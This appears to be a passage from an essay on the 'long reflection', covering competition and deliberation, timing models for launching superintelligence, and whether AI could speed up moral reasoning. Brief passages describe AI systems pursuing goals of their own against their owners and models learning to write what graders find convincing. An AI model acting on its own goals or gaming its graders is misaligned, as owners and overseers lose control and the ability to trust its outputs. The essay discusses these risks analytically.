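Competition is also better at correcting factual errors than moral ones. Slave-owning societies fought wars and traded for thousands of years without competition forcing them to give up slavery. Larks answers that practical work trains people to follow an argument and accept unwelcome results, habits they can then use in ethics. He concludes that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and even intergalactic expansion.

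This comes close to Cotton-Barratt's view of reflection as a continuing process. On that view, nobody has to keep a whole society from changing, so most of Hanson's and Larks's objections no longer apply. But someone could still act before the thinking is done.

### Letting competition continue while people think

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a way to protect deliberation without stopping everything else. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he uses "deliberation" to mean how people work out what they want, learn from each other and resolve disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He thinks competition distorts deliberation by pushing people to adopt the ideologies that spread best and to delegate decisions to whichever AI system is available first, even if they do not yet trust its judgement.

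Suppose two rivals, Alice and Bob, want time to think. They could agree to stop competing, but then they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano considers this too ambitious to rely on. Instead, each could have an AI system that earns money, provides defence and gains influence on its owner's behalf while Alice and Bob work out what they want. They would eventually tell their systems how to use what the systems have gained. A pause is the special case in which the rivals finish deliberating before they start competing.

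The arrangement works only if the AI systems do what their owners intend. If the systems best at competing have goals of their own, then to keep up with Bob, Alice must give power to a system that will eventually compete with her too. The future would then reflect whichever values are easiest to build into a successful AI, and neither Alice nor Bob would have chosen them.

Even with obedient AI systems, persuasion connects the two activities. Alice can learn from Bob only by listening to him, and Bob can use the conversation to manipulate her. They might deliberate separately for a long time, but they would learn nothing from each other, and one of them might become hostile before they met again. They might agree on rules against manipulation, if they can define it. One reader of the proposal added that Alice's intentions become a target as soon as her AI system acts on them. In a strange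 enough conflict, she may not know what she wants, and the system would have to interrupt her deliberation to ask.

Before the competition starts, neither side knows who will win, so both have a reason to promise fair treatment. But if their machines compete faster than they can negotiate, one side may be far ahead before they have agreed on anything, and that side then has less reason to compromise. Christiano suggests that the two sides make a minimal promise early, such as agreeing not to look at the result until they have reached a better agreement.

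This scheme allows much less time than MacAskill's 10,000 years. Christiano first imagined that biological humans would have at least ten years to deliberate, and perhaps a generation, but later said that even this might be unrealistic. The limit comes from rivals who act sooner; he estimates that waiting itself loses only about a billionth of the future's value per year. His best guess, which he did not think especially likely to be right, was that some people would keep deliberating for years or decades, protected by early agreements that stopped them from losing out by being slow.

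Like Larks, Christiano worries about losing the discipline of competition. A community that constantly gets facts wrong normally loses influence to people with more accurate views. Under his scheme, it would keep its resources and could spend them on projects that nobody really likes. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai suggested that people may have learned to reason as well as they do only because of competition, since Enlightenment standards of argument spread partly by conquest and partly because other societies needed them to keep up. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions do.

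Dai asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly, and thought it was easily more than 50 per cent. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would not prevent most of the hard ones. On his figures, removing competition would reduce the future's value by about 5 per cent, plus a little for the hard failures.

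Neither Dai nor Christiano derived these numbers from data, and their estimates differ because they disagree about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai pointed to a recent decline in public debate. For example, people close to him were convinced that the 2020 American presidential election had been stolen, and he could not persuade them otherwise. He agreed that this was not direct evidence of permanent decline. Christiano saw little empirical evidence that such decline is usually permanent. He thought most of the easy failures would come from people locking in a poor view before they had time to recover, so he would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. These restrictions resemble the short list of forbidden decisions offered in reply to Hanson, but they would protect people from their own haste as well as from each other's.

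The problem is large even at Christiano's lower figure. He rated it comparable in importance to AI alignment, and thought people were investing 10 to 100 times less in it.

### People whom reflection might not change

Most of these proposals assume that people will reconsider their values if they have enough time and safety. David Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some will not. One source is malevolence, which he uses to mean traits such as sadism, psychopathy and spitefulness. Some people with these traits would remove them if they could, but others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. The other is ideological fanaticism. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil, so their followers may reject the idea of reflecting.

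More time would not obviously help with either group. People correct an honest mistake once someone finds the flaw, but a person who thinks it is a sin to listen to objections can ignore them for 10,000 years. Althaus expects this to matter more in a rich future, because when nobody needs a job, fewer disputes will be about how to reach shared goals and more will be about the goals themselves, on which fanatics may refuse to trade or compromise.

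*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey on support for eternal punishment. The analysis covers 1,084 people in six countries, out of 3,082 who took part. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed that humans should create hell if it did not exist, that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent held all three views. The samples were not representative, and people often answer abstract questions carelessly. The survey also measured what people say now, whereas Althaus's claim concerns what they would want after long reflection.

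*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* takes the opposite view. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The essay's best guess is that the vast majority of humans, including those we would call bad actors, would then want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings, though it has no confident theory of whose values would turn out well. Neither side can test its prediction, because nobody has observed a person after centuries of reflection.

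The disagreement affects who should take part. Giving every living person an equal say seems fair and would bring in more points of view, but it would also give a say to people who want others to suffer. Christiano's scheme has a similar weakness, since it would protect a fanatic's resources as carefully as anyone else's. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics who held just 1 per cent of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. It also notes that internal protest did not bring down the most extreme regimes of the twentieth century. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A settlement that ended war for the sake of reflection would need some other way to deal with such regimes.

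## Mathematical models of when to stop waiting

Economists and philosophers have built models that weigh reasons for a long wait, such as high stakes, against reasons for a short one, such as the difficulty of restraining everyone. A model can show what a person has to assume about how dangerous the next century will be, and how quickly people correct moral errors by thinking, before a wait of 30 years, or of 10,000, makes sense. Estimates of the danger and the rate of correction have to come from outside the model.

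### Why an irreversible choice should clear a higher bar

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They assumed the government would later know more about what the land was worth. They concluded that it should develop the land now only if the expected benefits exceed those of preservation by a margin that reflects what it could learn by waiting.

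Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. The dam would yield 6 units of value in each of the next two decades. The untouched valley would yield 5 units in the first decade and then either 10 or nothing in the second, with equal chances. The government will find out which at the end of the first decade.

The government gets 12 units if it builds the dam now and an average of 10 if it never builds. It does better on average by waiting a decade, then keeping the valley if it proves valuable and building the dam if it doesn't. It then gets 5 units in the first decade and either 10 or 6 in the second, an average of 13 in total.

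Learning accounts for 2 of those 13 units, because a government that waited but learned nothing would do best to build the dam in the second decade, for a total of 11. Economists call these 2 units quasi-option value, the part of the value of delaying an irreversible choice that comes from what people learn in the meantime. If no information were coming, any dam that yielded more than 5 units a decade would be worth building at once. The prospect of information raises that threshold to 6⅔.

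The government in this example cares only about the average outcome, yet it behaves cautiously because one of its options would permanently rule out the others. Waiting helps only if the government gets new information in the meantime. If engineers could discover what the valley was worth only by starting to build, they would learn nothing by waiting.

This government loses one unit by waiting and is certain to survive into the second decade. A civilisation deciding how long to reflect also has to account for the chance that it will not survive the wait.

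### Waiting when the wait itself is dangerous

A simple timing model adds that chance. Let m be the background risk per year. Decision risk starts at p0 and shrinks at a rate of k a year as people learn. If people decide after t years, and care only about surviving the wait and then deciding well, then

chance of success = e^(−mt) × (1 − p0·e^(−kt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the decision then goes well. If p is the decision risk at some moment, another year of waiting lowers it by about k × p. The same year brings a chance m of disaster, which matters only if the decision would have gone well, so it costs about m × (1 − p). People should wait for as long as the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal when decision risk has fallen to

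p* = m / (m + k)

and the best wait is the time it takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/k) × ln(p0 / p*)

If p0 is already below p*, people should decide at once. The table assumes a starting decision risk of 20 per cent, chosen for illustration rather than taken from a source.

| Background risk per year (m) | Learning rate per year (k) | Decision risk at which to stop (p*) | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
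| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | None |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.001% | About 9,900 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 0.00001% | 145 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 100% | 0.000001% | 17 years |

Decision risk halves about every 7 years at a learning rate of 10 per cent, about every 700 years at 0.1 per cent, and about every 8 months at 100 per cent.

A wait of thousands of years is best only when learning is slow and waiting is very safe. When learning is slow but waiting is riskier, as in the second row, disaster is likely to strike before people have learned much, so they do better to accept a 20 per cent chance of error now. People who learn quickly soon have no errors left that are worth waiting to remove, however safe waiting is.

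The formula also sets a ceiling. Whatever the starting risk and the learning rate, the best wait is always shorter than 1/m years. Anyone who recommends 10,000 years must therefore believe that the background risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year. If decision risk starts at 20 per cent, the background risk has to be below about 1 in 125,000. (The cosmic cost of delay adds only about a billionth a year to m, so it hardly affects this.)

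Most of the benefit of waiting comes early, so a society that lost patience halfway would still gain nearly all of it. In the third row, 5,000 years of reflection would cut decision risk from 20 per cent to 0.13 per cent, and the remaining 4,900 years would add only 0.13 percentage points to the chance of success. That small gain may still be worth having if the whole future is at stake.

The second row's case against a long reflection assumes that people cannot reduce the background risk. Suppose a century of effort would reduce it from 0.1 per cent a year to 1 in 100 million a year. Humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving that century, and could then reflect for thousands of years until almost no decision risk was left. Its overall chance of success would be about 90 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it decided at once. This supports Ord's plan of reaching existential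 security first, if such security is achievable.

The model is a special case of one that Binder published in 2021 about when to deploy a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes Binder's model as a trade-off between the risk that accumulates while people wait and the one-off risk of the transition. Binder lets both risks change over time in any way. The best time to deploy is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance that deployment would go well equals the yearly background risk. With constant rates, that condition gives the formula for p*.

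The right value of m depends on whose survival counts. If the yearly risk to humanity as a whole were 0.1 per cent, it would be right to wait until the decision risk fell to 1 per cent. But a government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would stop waiting at 9 per cent. For people who count only those alive today, m is even larger, because nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

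### What waiting costs people alive today

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom was willing to accept delays of millions of years for the sake of future generations. In his 2026 paper he adopts a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure ageing and most diseases. He therefore compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in a risky operation but will certainly die without one, and rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

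In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. People alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a chance x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

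(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much life AI would add. If people gained only 20 years, it would fall to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. If m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m1 the rate afterwards (1/1,400), his assumptions imply that people should stop waiting when the risk of failure reaches

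(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

If safety never improves, k is zero and the threshold is again 97 per cent. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should stop waiting once it falls to about 19 per cent, so the best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent is 8 months. The first row of the earlier table has the same starting risk and nearly the same learning rate, but the best wait there is 30 years. Almost all of the difference comes from counting ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting.

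The next table gives the best waits for a selection of Bostrom's cases.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
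| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of 14.3 years when the starting risk is 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. A reader who re-ran the model found that the correct figure is 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result. Even in the paper's most extreme case, a 99 per cent risk that falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is only 58 years.

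These figures treat a year of life as equally valuable whenever it comes. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the extra centuries become less attractive, while the danger of dying soon matters almost as much as before. In the example with a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, the best wait then rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good as now, discounting also becomes a reason not to delay that improvement, and the best wait in the same example falls to zero.

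Discounting produces some very long waits, such as 612 years when an 80 per cent risk falls by 0.1 per cent a year. These waits do not support a long reflection, because at the model's death rate only about one in four million of the people whose interests are included in the model would still be alive at launch, and for the rest the result is the same as never launching.

People may also value their first extra decade more than their hundredth. In a version of the model that includes this, the 3 per cent discount and the better life after launch, the best wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Launching then would still have about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

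All these models also overstate how many people would die during a short wait, because they give everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Among 8 billion people that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people are still far from old age, so most of the deaths will come later. With the actual current death rate of roughly 0.8 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right wait is somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still much longer than 8 months.

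The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that anyone who prioritises the worst off should favour an earlier launch. One objection is that life beyond about 70 adds little for someone who has already had a full share, so the interests of the young, who have more time to wait, should count for more. Bostrom replies that people may think this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

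### Why Bostrom favours a short pause late in development

Bostrom doubts the simple model's assumption that AI becomes safer at a steady rate. Until researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, they have to work with theories and weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He expects safety to improve quickly at that point, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

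In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months after AGI exists, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the following five years, and 2 per cent after that. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent or more.

Those answers come largely from the assumptions. The first burst and the year after it last 1.3 years together, and another five years makes 6.3. In the model, the best time to stop waiting is therefore when progress slows down, and Bostrom chose the dates of those slowdowns. He presents the scenarios as illustrations and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The calculation supports the general advice to pause when a year of work removes the most risk, but it can't determine whether that pause should last one year or ten.

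If the months after AGI arrives are so productive, that is a reason to reach them sooner. In another scenario, AGI would arrive in ten years by default, and safety would improve by 5 per cent a year until then. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best plan is to obtain AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

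Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing any date in advance. In another model, people don't know how dangerous their AI system is, but they test it repeatedly as they make it safer, and launch or wait depending on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In a second, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 per cent. Expected value rises in both because, as Arrow and Fisher explained, people who wait can act on what they learn. Bostrom notes that this works only if decision-makers are willing to delay after a bad test result.

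Progress in ordinary medicine would justify a longer pause. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in the first scenario, starting from an 80 per cent risk, would rise from 6.3 to 18 years, or to 34 with a lower discount rate. In a discussion with readers, Bostrom said that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace. His argument against a long reflection is therefore strongest while people are still dying at today's rate, and weaker once a civilisation has cured ageing.

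He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one. If it exempted national security, the work might move into secret military programmes. Computing power could build up during the pause and cause a sudden leap in AI afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause for safety work, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months long. Governments could enforce a longer pause, but it would be more likely to outlast its purpose.

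The model recommends launching when risk falls below a fixed level. A year of safety work brings risk closer to that level, so if the model recommends a three-year delay today, it will recommend about two years next year. One reader worried that it would recommend three years again, and so postpone the launch forever, because next year's population will also have 40 years left. Bostrom warns in a footnote that people might still abandon the plan when the day arrives, through weakness of will. This could also happen if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

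### Objections to counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects first that Bostrom's model leaves out future generations. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a standard that Bostrom only wanted to explore. Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want. He believes most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

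Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that existing people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them, and that a count of life-years captures none of this. Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting standard as only one view in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible moral view gets some weight. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that concern for ageing parents favours haste. He left the wish for humanity to continue for a future analysis of existential risk.

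That reply is a reason to study the standard, but it leaves a large gap in the result. People alive today want humanity to continue, so even an analysis confined to their interests ought to include that wish. The best date is very sensitive to it. One reader reworked the case with a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Under the model, the longer wait would cut the chance of everyone dying from about 19 to 6 per cent, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

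Habryka, another participant, argued that by this standard, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. He also complained that the paper often drops its qualifications. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding "if only existing people matter". Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they valued current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. His examples were that they spend far more on services for the living than on preventing climate change, and that they leave debts to later generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

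*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends concern for the living by criticizing the argument that the few billion people alive now count for almost nothing beside the more than 10^23 lives the future might hold. The essay objects that this reasoning originally concerned disasters, such as an asteroid strike, that would permanently remove all intelligent life from Earth. An AI system that killed humanity might itself survive, so whether the two losses are comparable depends on what the AI's future would be worth. A reader of Bostrom's paper made the moral objection more directly, saying that no framework that makes the living a rounding error deserves to be taken seriously. But a person can reject such a framework and still give future people some weight, as the example with the 11-year wait does.

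Another reader objected to the 97 per cent threshold. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves some survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the threshold is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

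Häggström thinks that a decision this momentous needs the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis can inform the choice no matter who makes it. He also expected the actual decision to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate". Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, a person who objects to launching superintelligence still shares the risk if others launch it.

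The models also treat death as the worst outcome. The commenter cousin_it suggested that AI might obey a small group who used it to dominate everyone else forever. If some failures are worse than death, people should wait longer than the tables recommend. Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, argued that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, is a better gamble on a long life because it doesn't risk killing everyone. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the optimal wait, but he thought cryonics faced formidable social obstacles and noted that longevity research had been slow. Another reader pointed out that he shows how such a breakthrough would change the optimal wait but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

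### What the models leave out

Some errors may survive any amount of thought, because reflection may lead people confidently in the wrong direction or because there may be no fact that could settle the question. Suppose that a quarter of the initial 20 per cent decision risk is of this kind. With a 0.1 per cent background risk and a 10 per cent learning rate, the best wait falls from 30 years to 28. People would then act with a decision risk of about 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the simple model. Permanent errors are therefore a reason to expect less from reflection, but only a slight reason to shorten it.

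Rivals can shorten the wait much more. If a group sees a rival acting first as a total loss, a 5 per cent chance of that each year adds 5 percentage points to m and cuts the best wait from 30 years to zero. A 1 per cent chance cuts it to 7 years. If the rival would decide exactly as well as the group, it doesn't matter who acts first, and the best wait is still 30 years. A group that underestimates how well its rivals would decide will therefore act too early, and this gives the rivals a reason to hurry too.

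The largest gap is the learning rate, because the answer depends heavily on it and nobody knows its value for moral questions. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent and the learning rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. People who knew the rate would wait 30 years if it were 10 per cent and not at all if it were 0.1 per cent. People who could never find out should wait about 25 years. If they can track their progress, they can do better by starting to reflect and stopping early if decision risk isn't falling. AI developers can check their progress with imperfect safety tests, but moral philosophers have no comparable test of whether their errors are shrinking.

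## How much AI could shorten the reflection

In the timing models, the best length of time to wait depends mostly on how fast people learn. AI might speed up learning enormously by multiplying the amount of reasoning done each year.

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that people reflecting with AI might at some point make much more progress in a few years than humans without it could make in 1,000. The essay relies on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. The paper is about technological progress, so applying its numbers to ethics requires extra assumptions.

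### From a growth rate to a thousand years of research

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. When the paper appeared, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Companies' computing power for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and the number of systems of a given ability they could run on the same hardware was growing about 10-fold a year.

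This growth makes little difference to total research while AI contributes only a small part of it. It matters a great deal after what the paper calls human parity, when AI systems can together do almost all the research-related thinking that people can. The paper considers parity likely within two decades. For the ten years after parity, its conservative estimate is 5-fold growth a year and its aggressive estimate is 25-fold. The conservative case assumes that power shortages have stopped companies from training larger models. The aggressive case assumes that AI also speeds up its own improvement by writing better AI software, and the paper gives this a roughly even chance.

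To turn these rates into years of human research, let one unit be the work that today's ten million or so researchers do in a year. If AI starts at one unit a year and its effort grows g-fold every year, then after T years it has done

total = (g^T − 1) / ln g

| Years after parity | Total with 5-fold growth | Total with 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 194 |
| 3 | 77 | 4,900 |
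| 4 | 388 | 121,000 |
| 5 | 1,940 | 3 million |

AI would complete a thousand years of human research in 4.6 years in the conservative case and 2.5 years in the aggressive one. MacAskill's 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years would do far more, about 10 million units, but AI would match even that in 10.3 years (conservative) or 5.4 years (aggressive). Even if companies neglected ethics, giving it only a hundredth of the share of effort that people give it now, the thousand years of research would take 7.4 years instead of 4.6 in the conservative case.

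Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. By the formula above, AI would do 6 million years' worth of research in a decade of 5-fold growth. Accounting for both effects, the paper estimates that this decade would bring over 300 years' worth of technological progress.

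Running out of easy discoveries would slow a purely human reflection too. Duplicated work is a stronger objection to compressing the reflection, because it gets worse as more minds work at once. If duplication were so severe that 100 times as many researchers made progress only 10 times as fast, AI would need 8.3 years instead of 4.6 to match a thousand years of human research, or 4.6 instead of 2.5 with faster growth. Duplication alone therefore does not defeat the argument that AI could shorten the reflection. The more doubtful assumptions are that AI can do every part of the work and that it reasons about ethics at least as well as people do.

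### What more computing power does not speed up

People may want to keep some of the work for themselves, such as deciding which moral arguments are convincing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how far such tasks hold research back when computing power is unlimited. Let a be the share of tasks that AI can do. Let s, which lies between 0 and 1, measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Then

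greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − s))

The table shows how long a thousand years' work would take at that speed.

| Share of tasks AI can do | No substitution (s = 0) | Some substitution (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 years | 250 years |
| 90% | 100 years | 10 years |
| 99% | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1 year | 9 hours |

If people keep a tenth of the tasks for themselves, no amount of computing power will shorten the reflection to a few years. The forecast of weeks that Aldred reported makes sense only if people hand over nearly all the tasks to AI.

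Some steps in the reflection also have to happen one after another. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Roughly 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce a proof and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, reading it all aloud at 150 words a minute would take more than 1,200 years. But each agent wrote only about 13 million tokens on average, or six weeks of speech. The agents could pass ideas to each other, but no chain of argument and reply could be much longer than that.

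By this crude measure, each agent worked about 12 times as fast as a person talks. At that speed, a thousand years of consecutive debate would take about 80 years, however many agents took part, though faster hardware would shorten this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI system could concentrate on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes in a row. To do that within a decade, it would have to think thousands of times faster than a person.

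Thinking cannot always replace experience either. Many philosophical questions need no experiments, but the decisions a long reflection is meant to inform also depend on facts. For example, people might have to watch a society that has cured ageing for decades to find out whether its moral views still change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could get more out of existing data, design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. But someone would still have to check a simulated society against a real one.

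*Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) tested six models to compare how extra computation and extra information affect AI agents that are stuck on tasks. At 24 points where every model usually failed, extra information raised scores by 0.12 to 0.25. Extra computation raised them by 0.06 to 0.10 for four of the models, and by a statistically insignificant 0.03 for the two strongest, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet. If moral reflection gets stuck in the same way, more thought about the same facts may not get it unstuck.

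Public debate and consent take time because people and institutions can only move so fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times as fast, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that with only a day to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Fitting a thousand years into five would mean a 200-fold speedup, and the crisis would last about an hour and a half.

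Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much, according to the paper. But people could agree now that nobody will send probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval, which would leave time to reflect with AI's help later. They could also begin educating officials and designing institutions before AI reaches parity, so that some of this slow work is finished before AI speeds up the rest.

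Human checking would be a bottleneck even if it were very efficient. Suppose people can check research in a hundredth of the time they would need to produce it. In the first five years after parity, with 5-fold growth, AI would do about 1,940 years' worth of research, and today's researchers would need about 19 years to check it. Mathematicians already have a version of this problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says verification is the step that takes the most effort, because AI now produces papers much faster than people can referee them. It adds that a weak automatic checker can ruin a long run by letting false intermediate results accumulate and later work build on them.

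### Why philosophy is hard to train and to check

AI systems could do most of the checking if people could trust them to recognise good reasoning. Wei Dai doubts that anyone knows how to give them philosophical competence, his term for skill at solving philosophical problems. He thinks we understand scientific progress much better than philosophical progress. A physicist can say what result would refute a theory. Philosophers sometimes abandon a theory for good reasons, but they don't agree on what makes those reasons good.

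A developer can train a model to be better at mathematics by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding the correct ones. Open moral questions have no known answers, so the developer has to reward whatever the graders approve of. The model may then learn to reason well, or it may learn to write what graders find convincing. It is hard to tell which has happened, because the graders would approve of the result in both cases.

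Research on other tasks suggests that the lack of a way to check answers is a serious problem. Experiments in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) indicated that models need some form of verification to make the best use of extra thinking time, even in mathematics. A compressed reflection would also have a great many stages, and *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors tend to accumulate from one stage to the next when an AI judge guides a many-stage task with no checkable outcome.

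AI's ability in philosophy may lag behind its ability in other fields, which would weaken the compression argument. In an interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably fall dangerously far behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Companies also have more to gain from AI that writes software than from AI that does ethics. A society might then have AI that can build interstellar probes and argue persuasively for launching them before it has AI that can judge whether to launch them.

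Dai's proposed remedy is to work out metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it. Judging by related fields such as the philosophy of mathematics, he thinks this may take at least several decades. He therefore doubts that people can solve some of the problems AI raises without pausing AI development for decades. AI could help with metaphilosophy too, but people would again have to judge whether its answers were right.

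Human philosophers face the same difficulty, so 10,000 years of purely human debate might also go wrong. Dai's problem is therefore a weak argument for preferring slow human reflection to fast reflection with AI. It is a better argument against counting years of AI reasoning as years of progress, because if the systems reason badly about ethics, running them faster only produces more bad reasoning.

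### Whether AI could learn philosophy anyway

The fullest answer to Dai is *Can AI do philosophy?*, which Matthew Adelstein wrote under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they couldn't, he thinks AI would probably come closer to the right answers than humans do.

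His main argument is that people already know things they cannot verify. He is sure, for instance, that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. He also thinks philosophers have learned that some once-respected theories are false. People's ability to do philosophy is a by-product of evolution selecting for survival and reproduction, so developers who deliberately try to build clear-thinking AI should be able to do better than evolution did.

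He suggests two ways of doing it. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The graders should be able to recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own, just as many people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write like him. The resulting systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

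Carl Shulman, a researcher whose proposal the essay describes, would start by training several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuition and another to simplicity. Developers would test which rules work best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as physics, mathematics and forecasting. They would then ask the best-performing systems the moral questions.

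The first plan needs each generation to recognise skill greater than its own, and at some point a generation may be unable to. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Adelstein admits that philosophical arguments might be equally good in form but reach different conclusions, so that an ideal Kantian is no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian. His answer is to train several lines of AI separately and trust them where they agree.

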